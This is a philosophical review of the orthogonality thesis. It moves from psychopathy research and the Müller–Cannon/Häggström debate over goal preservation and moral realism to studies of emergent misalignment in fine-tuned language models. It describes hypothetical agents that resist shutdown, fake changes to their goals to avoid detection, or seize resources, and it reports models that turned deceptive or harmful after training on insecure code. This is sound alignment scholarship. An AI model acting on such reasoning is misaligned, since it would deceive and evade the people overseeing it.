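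The psychopaths erred by being too strict, saying for example that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to look reformed. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this motive. They told 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, so condemning every act would produce a poor score. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the other prisoners.

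That result can't show whether psychopaths make moral judgements of their own. The prisoners could have passed by knowing what other people condemn, just as an anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled the available studies and found only a small relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. So most psychopaths can probably tell you what is wrong, but it is harder to say whether they mean the same thing by "wrong" as other people do.

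The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that psychopaths lack a feeling, not a power of reason. In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), he argues against the view that people grasp moral requirements by reason alone. If that view were right, a fault in reasoning should explain why some people judge badly about morality. Nichols relied on Blair's 1995 findings to show that psychopaths judge badly, but he found no such fault in their reasoning. Psychopaths are about as intelligent as other people and can understand another person's point of view.

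Psychopaths do respond unusually to other people's suffering. In *The Psychopathic Individual* (1997), Blair, Jones and colleagues measured how much 18 psychopaths and 18 other offenders sweated while looking at pictures. The psychopaths reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. Nichols therefore traces their moral failings to a weak emotional response to other people's pain.

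The philosopher Jeanette Kennett denies that psychopaths reason well. In *Do Psychopaths Really Threaten Moral Rationalism?* (2006), she points to how often they wreck their own plans. They throw away good jobs for a moment's fun and return to schemes that have already failed. On her view, they don't care much about the difference between a good reason and a passing urge, so they look after themselves poorly and also treat others badly.

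Kennett had already argued, in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), that a lack of empathy could not be the whole explanation. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet they often care a great deal about doing right and treating people fairly. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who struggles to notice distress may be very upset by it once they do, and so does not lack concern. But Kennett is right that a wish to act morally can move someone who finds other people puzzling.

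An older experiment gives her some support. In *Response Perseveration in Psychopaths*, Newman, Patterson and Kosson (1987) had prisoners play a card game in which the chance of losing rose by ten percentage points every ten cards. Psychopaths played too long and lost more money. When the experimenters showed them their results so far and made them wait five seconds before the next card, they did as well as everyone else. They could evidently work out that it was time to stop but did not pause to do so, which looks more like a fault of attention than an inability to reason.

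Studies of psychopathy and the Iowa Gambling Task have had mixed results. Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Risky Decisions and Response Reversal*, found that psychopaths kept choosing the bad decks. Schmitt, Brinkley and Newman (1999), in *Testing Damasio's Somatic Marker Hypothesis With Psychopathic Individuals*, found that psychopathy made no difference to how prisoners played.

Part of the disagreement between Nichols and Kennett comes from the checklist. It counts impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals towards a high score, so high scorers are bound to include many poor planners. To find out whether callousness itself harms planning, researchers would have to study callous people who are not impulsive. Such people clearly exist. A swindler who spends six years winning a widow's trust, for example, is both callous and patient.

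Psychopathy as doctors measure it therefore often combines a lack of concern for others with poor self-control, and Kennett is right that psychopaths are not examples of pure reason. But there is little evidence that the lack of concern causes the poor self-control, or that it makes people much less intelligent. The swindler shows that human-level planning does not require caring about the victim. He presumably enjoys money and fears prison, though, so he is not an example of a mind without emotion.

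### What kind of ranking an agent needs

The evidence supports the claim that a capable agent needs some way of ranking what deserves its attention, but not the further claim that it must do this through human-like emotion or that it must be sociable. People can easily infer the second claim from the first because humans rank largely by feeling, and many of our feelings are about other people.

Part of the trouble is that "something like emotion" is vague. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon suggested in 1967 that emotions interrupt whatever an agent is doing when something more urgent comes up. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when its battery runs low and it stops cleaning to return to its dock. If that counts as something like emotion, then capable agents probably do need it, but the paperclip agent can have it too, and would need it to stop bending wire if the factory caught fire.

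If "emotion" means a feeling in a living body, or affection for others, then the claim that intelligent choice depends on emotion would limit the orthogonality thesis. But AlphaZero had neither and chose its moves very well. The players with spinal injuries had lost most bodily signals, and psychopaths lack much of the usual affection for others. These examples are evidence against treating bodily feeling or affection as a condition of good choice. Since none of them is a general intelligence without any feeling, they do not prove that such an intelligence could exist.

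Feelings help us deal with people, because we often predict how others will feel by imagining ourselves in their place. An agent with no feelings could not do this. The swindler can use his own fear and greed to guess at the widow's, even though he doesn't care about her. A machine without feelings would have to learn about people's reactions by observing them, much as a vet learns which movements hurt a horse. This may be slower and leave gaps, but a machine could study far more people than anyone ever meets. Like the mind without sympathy in Hume's account, it could predict grief without wanting to prevent it.

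Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, describe orthogonality as "not a free orthogonality", because an agent's goals affect which abilities it needs. A system that sorts family photographs, for example, needs computer vision but has little use for algebra. They nevertheless warn against assuming that an intelligent machine will resemble us. They propose that engineers deliberately give it human-like initial values, based on emotions that people share with other mammals, such as attachment, playfulness and distress at separation. It could then refine these values by observing people. This proposal would be unnecessary if intelligence already brought such emotions with it.

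Their example is a household robot that cooks the family cat after correctly working out that cats are nutritious. One might object that this robot isn't intelligent enough to understand families. A more intelligent one would know that the children love the cat and would cry for days if it were cooked. That robot would leave the cat alone if it wanted to spare the children, or if it expected their parents to switch it off.

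## Whether a more intelligent agent would revise its final goals

If greater intelligence made an agent better at questioning its own goals, perhaps no very intelligent agent would go on wanting only paperclips. People do question their goals. A lawyer who has wanted to be a judge since school may wonder at forty whether she should still want it, and take up teaching instead. Similarly, a robot clever enough to understand why the children love the cat might also be clever enough to ask whether nutritious meals are worth making a family miserable.

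Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this thought into an objection to the usual argument that AI endangers humanity. They state the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could bring about human extinction.

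Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that AI could escape human control, requires general intelligence, which is the kind people have, only more of it. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is true of instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's sense of the word. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" don't show that feathers can't be dark. Saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't help, because the thesis would then cover only that part, and the rest might rule out some goals.

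Müller and Cannon argue against the idea of a machine that understands the world better than we do and never questions its goal. They still accept that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Stepping outside the game

A chess program can beat every human player without threatening anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. In the usual stories, such a program becomes dangerous when it realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by weakening its opponent. Either realisation requires it to consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can see that the electricity supply matters to winning, it should also be able to see that some things matter more than winning.

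Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, might have. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it could think of bribing its opponent, or conclude that killing everybody would improve its chances. They don't suppose that it would conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two thoughts but not the last two.

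Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the Go-playing program could consider every thought on the list, since people can. Whether it would accept a thought depends on whether the thought is true, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, other things being equal, and a clever program won't think it is.

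Müller and Cannon mean something else by "better", so their example works only if keeping promises is better regardless of what an agent wants. Moral realists accept this, but many other people deny it.

Their other illustrations have a similar gap. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose because the child's enjoyment matters more. A general may give up a battle to win the war. Both look beyond the immediate task and see how to serve a goal they already had, whether the child's enjoyment or victory in the war. An agent that cared only about winning at Go would find only more ways to win, however widely it looked.

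### Four ways reflection might change nothing

Müller and Cannon ask what could stop a general intelligence from reflecting on its goals and acting on the result. They suggest four possibilities, and Häggström answers each:

- The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström agrees that this can't be true of a superintelligence, which by definition can do any thinking that people can.
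- It might be able to reflect but never do so. Häggström expects it to reflect a great deal on its instrumental goals, because choosing those well is a large part of intelligence. He leaves open how often it would examine its final goals, and says that this may depend on its design.
- It might reflect but never revise its goals. Häggström thinks this is nearly right, apart from some special cases in which other agents give it a reason to change.
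- It might revise its goals but not act on the new ones. Häggström rules this out because, in AI, a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but not that every general intelligence must. The orthogonality thesis requires only the possibility of one that doesn't. Their objection is stronger against the claim that no intelligent machine would ever change its goals.

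Häggström dismisses the last possibility a little quickly. An agent can't have a goal in his sense without acting on it, but it might conclude that it *ought* to have a different goal and still not adopt it. Many smokers wish they didn't want cigarettes but still want them. Whether a superintelligence could be in a similar position depends on how moral judgement relates to motivation.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

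An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve its present final goals, because those goals are usually less likely to be achieved if it changes them. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, and his old team would be more likely to lose. So as long as he wants his team to win, he has a reason to keep wanting it.

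Suppose the paperclip agent wonders whether it should care about forests instead. It works out what would happen if it kept its goal and if it switched:

| Choice | Expected paperclips | Expected hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 2 |
| Switch to the forest goal | 10 | 400 |

The agent needs some standard for comparing the rows. It still has the paperclip goal while it is deciding, so it compares 1,000 paperclips with 10 and keeps that goal. If it had cared about forests, it would have compared 2 with 400 and preferred the other row. A more intelligent agent might forecast the numbers more accurately, but that would change its decision only if the new forecast for the bottom row had more paperclips than the one for the top row.

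The reasoning doesn't apply to instrumental goals. As Bostrom points out, an intelligent agent will routinely change those as it learns. If wire became expensive, the paperclip agent would stop buying wire and look for scrap.

Dung uses goal preservation to answer Müller and Cannon. He says a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips could probably reconsider that goal, and might even write excellent papers on ethics. But it would have no motive to change its goal to match what it wrote, because doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips.

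### When changing the goal pays

Switching to a different final goal would sometimes produce more paperclips. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip agent, reads its code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the agent refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the agent obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips.

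The agent compares getting almost no paperclips with getting 10^17, and rewrites its goal. Even if it gave the captor only a one-in-a-million chance of keeping its word, the offer would be worth 10^11 expected paperclips. Häggström notes that the result depends on which decision theory the agent uses. Some theorists favour one under which the agent would apparently refuse, partly because nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in.

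Bostrom lists less dramatic exceptions. An agent might have a final goal of becoming compassionate. It might discard part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and would rarely affect its choices. Or it might change its goals because others have preferences about them, or won't make deals with an agent they can't trust.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) is mainly about how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could gain trust by changing its own goals. Suppose an agent promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Once she has helped, the agent would gain nothing by giving her the reward, so it wouldn't. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. If the agent could make itself hate breaking promises, and let her see that it had, she would help, and the agent would do better even by its original goals. This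 works only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function.

Complete honesty might leave an agent worse off, though. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if they can't tell which it is. An agent that couldn't lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so attackers could infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If the agent loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 in a raid, an honest agent loses 50 on average, while a known liar loses only 10.

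These changes needn't make an agent more moral, because they fit its goals to whatever the agents around it reward, which might be keeping promises or carrying out threats. The agent would do even better by only pretending to change, if it could avoid being caught, so Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence of change that is hard to fake.

A series of sensible changes can also end badly for the original goal. In one of their stories, a paperclip agent and a thumbtack agent form an alliance, and each agrees to care equally about both products. They then meet a third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They calculate that peace would bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip agent now hates paperclips, even though it chose well each time by the standard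 it had at that moment. To prevent this, it should have used the first change to make itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original standard.

How much an agent's goals would shift depends on its rivals. An agent much more powerful than everyone else would keep its goal, while one with a few powerful neighbours would probably adjust it somewhat. Miller and colleagues think that if many equally matched agents were competing for scarce resources, and the slightest handicap meant death, the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, one devoted almost entirely to influencing other agents. They count this as a counterexample only to the claim that intelligence and goals can vary freely in every environment. It gives little support to Müller and Cannon either, because the survivors would have converged through competition rather than by discovering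 which goals were worth having.

### Whether only the present goal may judge

The argument from goal preservation assumes that an agent would judge a new goal only by its present one. Müller and Cannon dispute this, because they think an intelligent agent could also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. If the argument is meant to prove that every intelligent agent would keep its goals, it therefore assumes what it is supposed to show.

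The goal-preservation argument is stronger as an argument about what is possible. An agent could, without contradiction, rank every choice, including choices about its own goals, by the number of paperclips it expects to result. Such an agent wouldn't reason its way out of wanting paperclips, because it would expect fewer of them if it stopped wanting them. A critic would then have to show that nobody could make such an agent highly intelligent, not just that people are different from it.

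The argument also covers only changes that an agent chooses. Much of what people care about changes without a decision. A student who volunteers at a hospice to improve her CV may find after three months that she cares about the patients, though she never decided to. If moral insight worked like this, goal preservation couldn't prevent it directly. An agent that foresaw such a change could avoid whatever might cause it, as a recovering gambler avoids casinos. But a system that is still learning might not foresee the change in time.

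People's final goals do change, but Dung suggests two reasons why the same might not be true of machines. The first is that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is unconvincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of something else, and a parent's love for a child is as good an example of a final goal as any. The second is that a machine's final goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if a person's don't. This is more plausible, but whether it is true of a particular machine depends on how people built it.

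Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they don't know clearly what they want. They try out various aims until one feels right, and other people can easily influence them. On his view, a machine that never changed its goal would do so because it knew clearly what it wanted, not because it lacked imagination. This explanation fits the lawyer if she never really wanted to be a judge, but it fits less well if she knew she wanted to be one and came to think that something else was more worthwhile.

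### Whether an agent that switched ever had the goal

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip-maximising agent couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips and must instead have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, then pursuing that.

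Miller and colleagues say something similar about an agent that tampers with the counter recording its success. They conclude that the agent wanted a high number on the counter all along and made progress in the world only as a means to that. This is reasonable if the agent would have tampered with the counter as soon as it learned how. But if people redescribe the goal of every agent that changes, goal preservation becomes true by definition, because no agent could count as having changed its final goal.

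To test whether an agent's goals last, we have to settle what they are beforehand, from its design or its past behaviour, and then see what happens when it learns more. Otherwise we can redescribe its goals afterwards to fit what it did. For example, a man might spend ten years hunting his brother's killer, find him playing with his small daughter, and go home. We could say that the man's goal had always been revenge unless there was a daughter, but no one, including him, would have said so the day before, and the description doesn't explain what he did.

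The redescription doesn't make the orthogonality thesis true by definition, because it leaves open whether a highly intelligent agent could want paperclips without any hidden clause about worthier goals. Müller and Cannon could accept Häggström's redescription and still say that every general intelligence has such a clause. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of this kind. He thinks the assumption might be false if there are moral truths that intelligent agents discover and obey.

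### From moral truth to moral action

Armstrong wrote his defence of the orthogonality thesis partly to make people who expect a clever AI to find the right morality argue for that view instead of assuming it. Dung finds an argument of the required kind in the work of Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. It is a fuller version of the objection that Danaher reconstructed, and with its last step made explicit it runs like this:

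1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that discovers what is right is moved to do it.
4. That motive prevails over its other motives.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would do what is right.

In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström calls this combination of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his case. The argument depends on all four premises being true. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a probability of only about 0.24.

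Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% favoured its denial. The argument also depends on moral truths applying to machines. If what is good for a creature depends on its kind of life, as Foot thought, a machine might discover truths about human good that gave it no reason to act.

Müller and Cannon suggest that someone who rejects moral realism must treat every goal as equally good, and so can call human extinction bad only "in my ethics". Häggström, who doubts moral realism himself but argues about ethics almost every day, calls this a straw man.

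The best defence of the claim that an intelligent agent would discover moral truths compares them with mathematical ones. People worked out by reasoning alone that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which can't be seen or touched. An agent capable of taking over the world's steel industry would have to be good at this sort of reasoning, and it would be odd if that ability failed only in ethics. The agent would also have a practical reason to study morality, because to predict who would resist it, it would need to know what people think is worth defending.

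This is a good argument, but an agent with almost any goal has a reason to correct its mathematical mistakes, and it may have no such reason to correct its moral ones. An engineer who gets the mathematics wrong builds bridges that fall down. An agent that wants to make paperclips could be wrong about what is really right and still make just as many, as long as it knows what people *believe* is right. The agent could also lack the further faculty that Bostrom thought moral insight might require.

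Dung mentions Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which seems to give the defence some support. However, two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic supporters, and many of the scientists who fled were Jewish and had little choice. All of these scientists were also human, and presumably had some sympathy and sense of fairness for their intelligence to work on.

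Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other. If so, developers might be unable to remove a system's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its intelligence. Dung replies that the suggestion concerns moral ability, not final goals. But being sensitive to someone's distress may involve caring about it as well as noticing it, in which case his reply doesn't fully answer Railton. Railton's suggestion concerns how minds are likely to develop, so evidence from real systems could count for or against it.

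Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. In the 2020 survey, about 41% of the specialists favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, which denies that such judgements necessarily motivate. If the specialists' views on internalism were unrelated to their views on moral realism, about 27% would accept both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

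Many internalists say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even the strongest form of internalism wouldn't save the argument, because its defenders can say that Dung's machine, which calls killing wrong and then kills, wasn't sincere in its judgement. They can say the same of an ethics professor who gives good advice but feels no pull to follow it.

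The argument uses "discovers what is right" in two senses, which is the same fault that Müller and Cannon found in the argument for existential risk. A highly intelligent agent may well be able to say correctly what people ought to do, but it need not be motivated to act on that. The phrase could instead mean making a judgement that by definition includes a motive, but nobody has shown that high intelligence leads to that kind of judgement.

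A defender can answer that the professor lacks knowledge as well as a motive. Someone who has never felt pain might know everything about nerves and still not know what is bad about a burn. On this view, an agent that fully understood suffering would see a reason to prevent it, and that reason, rather than a definition, would move the agent to act. This improves the argument by partly explaining how understanding could produce a motive. Yet torturers have felt pain, and they rely on knowing what it is like. The agent would also have to mind other people's pain as well as its own, and understanding pain doesn't seem to be enough for that.

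Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, defends the more modest claim that one possible path to a safe AI is for the machine to discover our moral values for itself and come to share them. She doesn't say that this must happen, so her claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that even if externalists are right that moral judgements don't motivate by themselves, an AI might still commit itself to a course of action on the basis of its moral judgements. For example, developers might give it a standing desire to do whatever is right. Greater intelligence would then help it find out what is right, but its good conduct would depend on the developers having succeeded in giving it that desire.

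Even a sincere moral judgement might not decide what an agent does. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and counts an act of theft as a loss of 5. It has a moral motive but will still steal steel whenever the theft yields at least six paperclips. One might object that acting against one's moral judgement is a human weakness that no fully rational agent would share. That may be true of an agent with practical reasonableness, but an agent can be good at planning without being reasonable in that sense. This agent gives its moral motive exactly the weight that its utility function assigns.

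Even if all four premises are true, people might not survive, because that depends on what morality requires. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A moral superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe goes to this purpose and people keep the Milky Way. Dung says that if our extinction were the best outcome, we probably ought not to resist it.

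There are also possibilities between a world where nearly any goal can last and one where every intelligent agent ends up with the same morality. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström describes an agent whose goals change but may eventually settle into one of perhaps a few dozen stable sets, some good for people and some terrible. Developers then couldn't make just any goal last, but an agent's initial goals would still greatly affect which ones it ended up with.

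### Acting within a practice

Peli Grietzer argues in *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, that rational people don't have final goals of the kind discussed so far, which an agent could state, keep or exchange. He thinks they act within practices, a term he takes from MacIntyre. A practice, such as mathematics or friendship, includes ways of acting, standards for judging what people do, and the skills and resources they need to do it.

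His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who asked what makes mathematics good. Tao listed many qualities, such as elegant proofs and strong theorems, but he thought the best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to new ones. Évariste Galois, for instance, wanted to know which equations a certain kind of formula could solve, and his answer helped create a theory of symmetry that mathematicians now use in many other fields.

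It is hard to say whether Galois's work was a means or an end. It was good mathematics in itself, and part of what made it good was that it led to more good mathematics. Grietzer thinks this is typical of practices, and sums it up as "promote x x-ingly". Mathematicians promote mathematics by doing it well, and friends deepen a friendship by being good friends.

A practice can have this structure only if doing it well is normally also roughly the best way, within the practice, to help it flourish. Grietzer admits exceptions. If a billionaire offered mathematical research a hundred billion dollars on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics more than any theorem, but it would not be good mathematics.

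Grietzer's mathematician wants to influence the future of mathematics mainly by contributing good work to it. Someone who simply wanted as much mathematics as possible might instead forge results to attract funding, threaten rivals, or take over the planet to build computers.

The argument for goal preservation applies much less to such a person. Tao says that what counts as good mathematics depends on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep debating and updating their standards. A young mathematician who loves clever calculations may come to prefer general theories after seeing how much they explain. She doesn't judge her new taste by whether it will produce more clever calculations. Her understanding of good mathematics has improved, somewhat as Ruth's understanding of looking after her father did.

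An instrumentalist could say of the mathematician, as of Ruth, that she had one final goal throughout. Grietzer accepts that people like her can be described as maximising a utility function, though he thinks the function would look unnatural. He goes too far in saying that rational people don't have goals, since someone saving for a deposit on a flat has a goal and isn't irrational. He is more convincing in saying that much of what people value most doesn't divide neatly into means and ends.

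His main claim is that people who build AI would do better to aim for agents that act within practices. He thinks such agents would be more stable and would more easily understand and support what people care about. His proposal doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, and he grants that agents which simply maximise some outcome may also be a natural kind of agent.

### Practices that harm outsiders

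An AI devoted to mathematics might still want more computers. Grietzer asks which of its actions would count as doing mathematics. Running a program to check a calculation seems to count, while stripping the Earth for computing power seems not to. But mathematicians need offices, pens and computers, and the standards of good proof don't determine how anyone should get them.

He therefore adds supporting practices, such as teaching, coaching and therapy, which help other practices without taking them over, but these raise the same difficulty. In his example, an AI on Mars gives a married couple excellent therapy and strips the Earth for computing power to become an even better therapist. The couple might have no complaint about how it treats them.

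Grietzer's answer is that kindness, honesty and respect are practices too, and that they apply to whatever else an agent does. A kind agent wants more kindness in the future, but will pursue it almost entirely by kind means. He suggests giving it a score for how kind an act is, and a smaller maximum score for how much kindness the agent can expect from itself later. Suppose the maximums are 10 and 3:

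| Act | Kindness now | Future kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort a friend | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Comfort the friend a little less and teach a class on listening | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Deceive the friend to gain influence for later good works | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agent would teach the class because doing so gives up only a little kindness now. It wouldn't deceive its friend, however much kindness it expected later, because future kindness can add at most 3 points. An agent that maximised total kindness would have no such limit, and might deceive many people if it expected enough kindness to result.

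If developers could build such an agent, it would be much safer than one that maximised anything. But conquest fits Grietzer's formula as well as kindness does, since an empire that conquers skilfully gains soldiers and tribute for further conquests, and its generals may take pride in the art and teach it to their pupils. Grietzer concedes that some bad ways of acting can also spread themselves. An agent's intelligence therefore doesn't determine whether its practices would be good for people.

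A machine could even have a practice of making paperclips. It would care about the spring of the wire and the smoothness of the bend, and it would refuse to pass off bad clips as good ones. It might be content with a few thousand beautiful clips a year, which would make it far less dangerous than the original paperclip agent. But if it needed better steel and could get it by tearing down a building, nothing in the craft would lead it to check whether people lived there.

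## What trained AI systems show

A machine that had learned from human writing would know that people live in buildings and hate to lose them, even if it didn't need to know this to make paperclips. Today's best-known AI systems learned from human writing, so we can examine whether systems that know about human values also act on them.

The behaviour of trained AI systems cannot show that a highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to make paperclips is logically impossible. But if training consistently produced kind systems, that would count against the stronger claim that current training is about as likely to produce one final goal as another. Consistently producing vain or servile systems would also count against it, because the claim is false if training favours any one kind of character.

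### Values learned along with words

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the model's answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that such a model takes in human values along with human knowledge. People mostly write what their readers will accept, so a model that predicts their writing will mostly produce acceptable text. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong".

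Heylighen argues that a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will draw on what people have written about wire, machinery and factories. He says it won't suggest using human bodies as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step, though he allows that discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment might. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because the same process selects their answers for both truth and decency.

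He says that these models have "acquired preferences" rather than the inherent values of living things, and that users supply the models' goals. Since companies keep the systems that please people, he worries more about flattery than rebellion. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everything might encourage a user's delusions.

If Heylighen is right, capability and human values go together in systems trained in this way. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because someone might build a capable system without human values in another way, but we could learn little from the thesis about the systems people use.

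But human writing also contains swindlers, tyrants and murderers, and a model has to predict their words too, including what the killer in a thriller would say next. The sentence "Killing innocent people is" would probably end differently if a warlord were speaking. So learning to predict text teaches a model to write as many kinds of person, and something else has to determine which kind answers a user's question. Heylighen expects training on people's ratings to strengthen the good tendencies. It probably does, but then the model's decency depends on that later training as well as on the human writing.

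His example about killing also shows only what a model would say. People might mean three things when they say a model has a value. It might represent the value, meaning that something inside it registers whether an act is cruel. It might state the value by answering that cruelty is wrong. Or it might act on the value by avoiding cruelty even when cruelty would help it finish a task.

Some language models describe themselves in ways that don't match their behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on each of six sets of harmful examples. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of examples. Each set came from a narrow field, such as financial or medical advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and also described themselves as misaligned,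 meaning that their aims conflict with what people want from them. Others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as well-behaved AI systems.

### A lesson in bad code

These experiments followed a discovery that Betley and colleagues made by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the user was not warned about. When they asked the model about other things, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

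Betley and colleagues found that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The model therefore still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

They also ran two controls. In one, they fine-tuned models on secure code, and in the other, they used flawed code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a computer security class. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control produced the effect. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the assistant slipping in flaws that the user hadn't asked for.

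Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice made no such suggestions. Subtly wrong advice made models slightly more misaligned than absurdly wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

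The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. They also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The bad behaviour therefore can't come only from fine-tuning wearing away a model's safety training.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the coding experiment with four models. They asked each version the eight selected questions 30 times and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers:

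| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also got somewhat worse after training on secure code, so part of their decline probably came from any narrow fine-tuning. But insecure code did much more harm in all four models.

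The models that started recommending crimes did not become noticeably less capable. Costa and Vicente gave them 228 questions from a standard test covering 57 academic subjects and found no statistically detectable drop in any model's score. For two models the best estimate was a drop of about 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a long plan, and these models are well behind the best current ones.

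### Why the lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues think the fine-tuning brings out a character that the model had already learned to imitate. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, and looked for those that became more active after the fine-tuning. The feature with the most influence on misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

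In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in four other models. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model trained on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code learns to write such code and also begins to form a representation of the kind of author who would write it.

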